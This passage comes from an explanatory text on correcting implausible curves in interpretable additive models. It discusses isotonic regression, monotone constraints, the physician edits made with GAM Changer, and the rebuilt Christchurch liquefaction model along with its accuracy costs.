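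| Confidence band | Wide, but can look narrow in a tail | Often narrow | Narrow if cases are plentiful | Narrow if cases are plentiful | Narrow if cases are plentiful | Narrow if cases are plentiful |
| Other bins or algorithms | Often stays, with a different size | Changes or disappears | Stays | Stays | Stays in additive models, disappears within subgroups | Stays |
| Random hold-out | Fades | Predicts no better than a curve without it | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
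| Blocked hold-out | Fades | Predicts no better than a curve without it | Fails if the habit is local | Fails if practice or conditions differ | Changes with the mix of cases | Holds |
| Another dataset | Absent | May return with the same method | Absent if recording differs | Returns where practice or conditions are alike | Changes with the mix of cases | Returns |
| Looking up the cases | Nothing in common | Few or no cases at the bend | A shared value, date or device | A shared treatment or condition | Mostly one subgroup | Only the extreme value in common |
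| New measurements | Fades as cases are added | Fades as cases are added | Disappears with correct values | Disappears once the variable is in the model | Each subgroup has its own curve | Stays |

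## Correcting an implausible curve and what the correction costs

Someone who knows why a curve turns the wrong way must still decide what the model should predict for new cases in that range. New measurements are the best remedy because they add information, but they can take years, and people may need the model sooner. The other remedies are to replace the data with someone's judgement or to make no prediction in that range.

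| Remedy | When it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the curve and flag it | The pattern will hold for the cases the model will score | A flag does nothing if nobody reads it |
| Collect more cases in the stretch | Chance is the likely cause | Time and money |
| Add the missing variable and refit | Someone can measure it | Every future case needs the measurement too |
| Flatten or interpolate | Only a short stretch is wrong | The new level is a judgement |
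| Make the curve monotone after fitting | The direction is certain | The other curves were fitted alongside the old one |
| Constrain the curve during fitting | Every feature's direction is certain | A related feature can take over the violation |
| Withhold predictions in the stretch | A person can decide instead | The most extreme cases get no help from the model |

Withholding predictions over the implausible stretch of a curve does little harm if few cases fall there. In Christchurch, refusing to score sites with groundwater less than 0.7 m down would affect about 0.4% of the training sites. In a town where most sites have groundwater that shallow, the model would be nearly useless, though its predictions for those sites would have been poor anyway.

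Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction*, tested a similar idea for patients with missing measurements. They set aside the most uncertain 30% of records for a person to review. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) for the remaining patients rose by 0.013 in one group and 0.061 in another. This shows that the difficult records were the right ones to set aside, but not that reviewers would judge them better than the model.

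### Isotonic regression on three bins

Suppose risk should rise with a feature, but the last three bins of its curve have scores of 0.9, 1.2 and 0.3, based on 400, 100 and 20 cases. The simplest repair is to raise the last bin to 1.2, which flattens the end of the curve. Interpolation can't repair the end of a curve because it draws a straight line across the implausible section and needs a reliable point on each side.

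Isotonic regression finds the rising curve closest to the original, measured by the squared change in each bin times its number of cases. It looks for neighbouring bins in the wrong order and replaces both scores with their weighted average:

(100 × 1.2 + 20 × 0.3) / 120 = 1.05

The scores are now 0.9, 1.05 and 1.05, and no bin is out of order, so the procedure stops. If the average had been below 0.9, the procedure would have pooled all three bins.

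The thin bin moves by 0.75, which multiplies the odds for its 20 cases by about 2.1, while its neighbour moves by only 0.15. Without the weights, the average of the last two bins would be 0.75, which is below 0.9, so all three bins would end up at 0.8 and 20 unreliable cases would have changed the score of 400 reliable ones.

Even with weights, isotonic regression uses the suspect cases, which lowers the middle bin from 1.2 to 1.05. If the 20 cases are recording errors, flattening the end of the curve at 1.2 is better because it ignores them. Neither repair lets the curve keep rising, so both will underestimate the risk in the tail if it is actually above 1.2.

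InterpretML implements this method as *monotonize*, a function that adjusts one curve in a finished model. By default it chooses the direction from the curve itself, so it preserves the error if most of the curve runs the wrong way. Specifying the direction is safer. The function doesn't change pairwise terms, so they can still reverse the effect of a curve that now looks correct. If a feature's effect must be monotone everywhere, the documentation advises excluding every pairwise term that includes that feature.

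### How a related feature gets round a constraint

Many boosting programs can impose a direction during fitting instead, by rejecting any split that would break it. Garve, in *Monotone models*, a discussion on InterpretML's GitHub page, asked for this option and argued that editing a finished model only alters its output. Caruana replied with an example in which a dataset contains two copies of a feature and the analyst constrains only one. Using the scores from the last example, the two curves could come out like this:

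| Feature value | Constrained copy | Unconstrained copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Middle | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| High | 1.2 | −0.9 | 0.3 |

The constrained curve looks right, but the predictions have not changed. Real datasets seldom contain exact copies of a feature, but they often contain related features that can partly offset the constraint.

For this reason, InterpretML's developers generally recommend fitting without constraints and making the curve monotone afterwards. They later added an option to constrain the curve during fitting, but suggest using it only for investigation or when the analyst is certain that the underlying process is monotone, as in some physical systems. Caruana agreed that fitting with constraints is best if every feature must be monotone, because no unconstrained feature is then left to absorb the violation.

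Salvadé and Hillel argue for constraints during fitting because the algorithm can then find the best model that obeys the rules, whereas a later repair may lose accuracy, especially if the violation is large. The earlier example of two blood tests that always agree shows this drawback of editing. One pair of curves was 2, 4, 6 and −1, −2, −3, which add up to the correct scores of 1, 2 and 3. Using isotonic regression to stop the second curve from falling flattens it at −2 and changes the scores to 0, 2 and 4. The effect is now twice as steep as it should be because the first curve still includes the extra rise that offset the second curve's fall.

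An analyst could keep the edited curve fixed and refit the others around it, but the refitted curves might reproduce the violation. Checking for related features before choosing a method is therefore worthwhile.

### A constraint that removed cancer stage from a model

In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) constrained a model during fitting and examined what happened to the constrained features. They used boosted trees to predict whether bladder cancer would return in 435 trial patients. Doctors expect more advanced tumours to return more often, but in these data the rate fell from 45.1% at the least advanced stage to 28.4% and then 18.8%. The team suspects this is because patients with worse disease received stronger treatment.

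Researchers tested the model by making one risk factor slightly worse for each patient and checking whether the predicted risk fell. It fell in 74.3% of cases for tumour stage and 90.2% for carcinoma in situ, a flat, high-grade form of the cancer. They then refitted the model with seven risk factors constrained so that worse values could not lower the predicted risk. After refitting, the test found no such falls, and the AUC was 0.723, compared with 0.718 before.

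However, the constrained model hardly used tumour stage. Of 18 features, stage typically ranked 17th in importance and carcinoma in situ last. Isotonic regression would have the same effect on the three recurrence rates. They fall at every step, so the closest curve that never falls is flat, at the overall rate of 35.2%.

Abbas and colleagues consider a model with no stage effect safer than one with a reversed effect. That is reasonable, but the other features made up for the lost accuracy, and some of them may reflect the same treatment pattern. The team had removed the most obvious candidates, the composite features that contain stage. At trial sites left out of training, the AUC was 0.721 with and without the constraints. All the sites belonged to one trial, so this doesn't show which model would do better where doctors treat patients differently.

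### Physicians edit two hospital models

*Interpretability, Then What?* presents GAM Changer, a tool that displays each curve in a web browser. The user can select part of a curve and drag, flatten, interpolate or delete it, or make it monotone with isotonic regression weighted by the number of cases.

A physician on the team used the editing tool to change a model that predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's data cover 26,564 patients at a large hospital. One feature is systolic blood pressure, measured as the difference from normal for the child's age. The predicted risk peaked at 15 mmHg below normal and then fell as the pressure dropped further, although very low blood pressure is a danger sign. Of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool, only 19 had a pressure more than 20 mmHg below normal. The physician flattened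 the curve below −15 mmHg, which set the feature's contribution to 0.38 for every patient in that range.

Most readings that low are probably measurement errors, so the edit may cause false alarms. The physician accepted this because missing a child with sepsis is worse. The curve also rises suddenly for pressures more than 95 mmHg above normal. Those readings are probably errors too, and the team kept the rise for the same reason.

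The physician also removed several small dips in risk at high temperatures, calling a model without such unpredictable behaviour "deeply safer". The worry was that a child might die because their temperature fell in one of the dips and the model gave no warning.

At breathing rates above normal, the model's predicted risk of sepsis fluctuated. A straight line would have smoothed out the fluctuations, but it would also have removed a plateau at moderately high rates, which are common in children who have asthma or bronchiolitis but not sepsis. Isotonic regression removed the dips and kept the plateau.

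A hospital that prefers false alarms to missed cases can lower its threshold for acting instead of editing the curves. If missing a case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should act whenever the risk exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Lowering the threshold keeps the prediction a best estimate of the risk, but it produces more alarms across all patients. Editing the tail adds alarms only where the data are unreliable, which is a good reason to do it as long as users know that the score there includes a safety margin.

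The team also edited the pneumonia model's drop in risk after age 100. The drop may be due to chance, or people who live that long may be unusually resilient. Without strong evidence of resilience, the physicians did not want to risk denying care to very old patients, so the team raised the end of the curve to match the risk for slightly younger patients.

The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the tool and turned two correct predictions into false alarms, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. Because such edits barely change overall accuracy, GAM Changer shows accuracy for the affected patients separately. It also showed that a disproportionate number of these patients were women, who tend to live longer.

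For both models, the 5,000 patients came from the training data, so these figures don't show how the edits would affect predictions for new patients. The team planned to monitor the edited sepsis model in a large hospital.

### Seven data scientists and one loan curve

The GAM Changer team also interviewed seven data scientists, four from finance, two from healthcare and one from media. All already used additive models and had answered an advertisement on InterpretML's message board, so they were probably more interested in editing than most data scientists.

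All seven had seen curves that contradicted expectations, and many had to fix them. Lenders, for instance, must explain a refusal to the applicant, which is hard if the model penalizes something that seems like a strength. Some dropped the feature. One trained many models and chose an accurate one with the expected trends. Another automatically smoothed the curves and made them monotone, and reported that this improved accuracy in use.

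The participants then tried GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether borrowers repay their loans. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt than to those with a little more. Five participants thought this made sense, since people without debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway. One wanted the curve to be monotone and thought other features would account for inexperience, and the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth would have consulted finance experts before changing it.

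People who agree about what a curve means can still disagree about whether to change it. One participant worried that with a tool for editing curves, "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Another felt that retraining until the model learns the expected pattern is more objective than editing. But choosing among many models by how their curves look also imposes the analyst's expectations, and it leaves less of a record than editing does.

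### Rebuilding the Christchurch model

Hsiao and colleagues corrected their Christchurch earthquake model much more extensively. They changed the curves for groundwater depth, shaking and distance to the river, along with the three pairwise terms that combine these features. They left elevation unchanged because its meaning is unclear, and slope because it has little influence.

For groundwater, they read the curve's height at 100 evenly spaced depths and discarded the points they considered implausible, at depths below 0.7 m and between 1.0 and 1.5 m. To the remaining points they fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

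f(x) = c / (1 + e^(−a(x − b))) + d

A sigmoid curve only rises or only falls, and it levels off at both ends. The researchers also replaced the curve for ground shaking with a sigmoid. A sigmoid fitted poorly for distance to the river, so they drew a step by hand, high near the water and low farther away. They reasoned that an open riverbank gives the ground somewhere to slide, and that past a certain distance the bank no longer has an effect.

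Unlike isotonic regression, this method replaces the whole curve without accounting for the number of cases. About 41 of the 100 points lay beyond 3.70 m, where there are very few sites.

For each pairwise term, the team added the two new curves to make a new heat map and rescaled it to the original's lowest and highest values. They replaced a cell only if the new and old values differed by more than 40% of the original's range. For groundwater and shaking, this changed about 12% of the 900 cells. They chose 40% so the rule would replace about as many cells as an alternative that measured each difference relative to the cell's own value. The alternative mostly changed cells that were already near zero and missed the implausible corner.

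| Measure on test sites | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| False positives, share of all sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| False negatives, share of all sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |

The edited model predicts spreading more often. Lowering its intercept could remove some of the extra false positives but could not restore the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks the sites.

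### Counting the same effect twice

A pairwise term should contain only what the two features' own curves cannot express. The team's replacement values are sums of those curves, so they contain no interaction. If shallow water contributes 0.5 and strong shaking 0.7, the two curves already add 1.2 to the score. A heat map that contributes another 1.2 doubles the effect, and the odds rise by a factor of 11 instead of 3.3. The rescaling changes the amount of double counting but does not remove it. Groundwater appears in two of the edited heat maps, so a site's score can include its effect three times.

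Site 2639, by the river, had shaking of 0.52 g but did not spread. The original model predicted this correctly, and its heat map for distance and shaking contributed −3.7. The edited heat map contributes +3.2. This increase of 6.9 multiplies the predicted odds of spreading by about 1,000, and the prediction is wrong.

Hsiao and colleagues argue that the edited model's logic is correct for this site and that a factor missing from the model, such as soil type, probably prevented the spreading. Engineers have good reason to expect more spreading near a river under strong shaking, but that knowledge supports only the direction of the effect. Its size, 3.2, comes from stretching the new heat map to the range of the old one, whose extreme values belonged to other combinations of distance and shaking.

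Setting the implausible cells to zero would have been a more cautious correction. The two curves alone would then have determined the combined effect, and this term would have raised the score at site 2639 by 3.7 instead of 6.9.

### What a loss of accuracy means

The edits corrected 56 wrong predictions on the test sites and made 109 correct ones wrong. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split this uneven would occur about 1 time in 20,000. If the changed sites were clustered as strongly as in the earlier example, where 21 sites counted as about five independent ones, it would still occur only about 1 time in 25. So at least some of the patterns the team removed were probably real in this earthquake's data.

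Correcting the dip for shallow groundwater can't account for much of the loss, because so few test sites have water that shallow. The edit for strong shaking is a more likely source, since the edited model predicts spreading at the most strongly shaken sites, and most of them did not spread. The paper gives only the combined result of all six edits, so we can't tell whether correcting the dip alone would have caused any loss.

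Accuracy on held-out cases can fall even when an edit is right, because those cases usually share the peculiarities of the training data. The table shows what to expect from removing a reversal, depending on what caused the reversal.

| Cause of the reversal | Effect on held-out cases from the same source | Where removing it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | None, or a small gain | All new cases in the stretch |
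| Treatment | A loss | Deciding who should get the treatment |
| Recording habits | A loss | Places that record differently |
| Missing variable | A loss | Places where the variable takes other values |
| Real effect | A loss | Nowhere |

The asthma term in the pneumonia model gives the clearest reason for editing. Removing it protects patients with asthma whom a doctor might otherwise send home, and no test on the original records could show this benefit.

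A missing variable probably caused the implausible curve in Christchurch, so the edited model might do better in a district with different soil. It might also do worse, and finding out would require data from elsewhere.

### Constraints when data are few

*Incorporating Shape Knowledge into Regression Models* tests whether shape constraints help with small samples.
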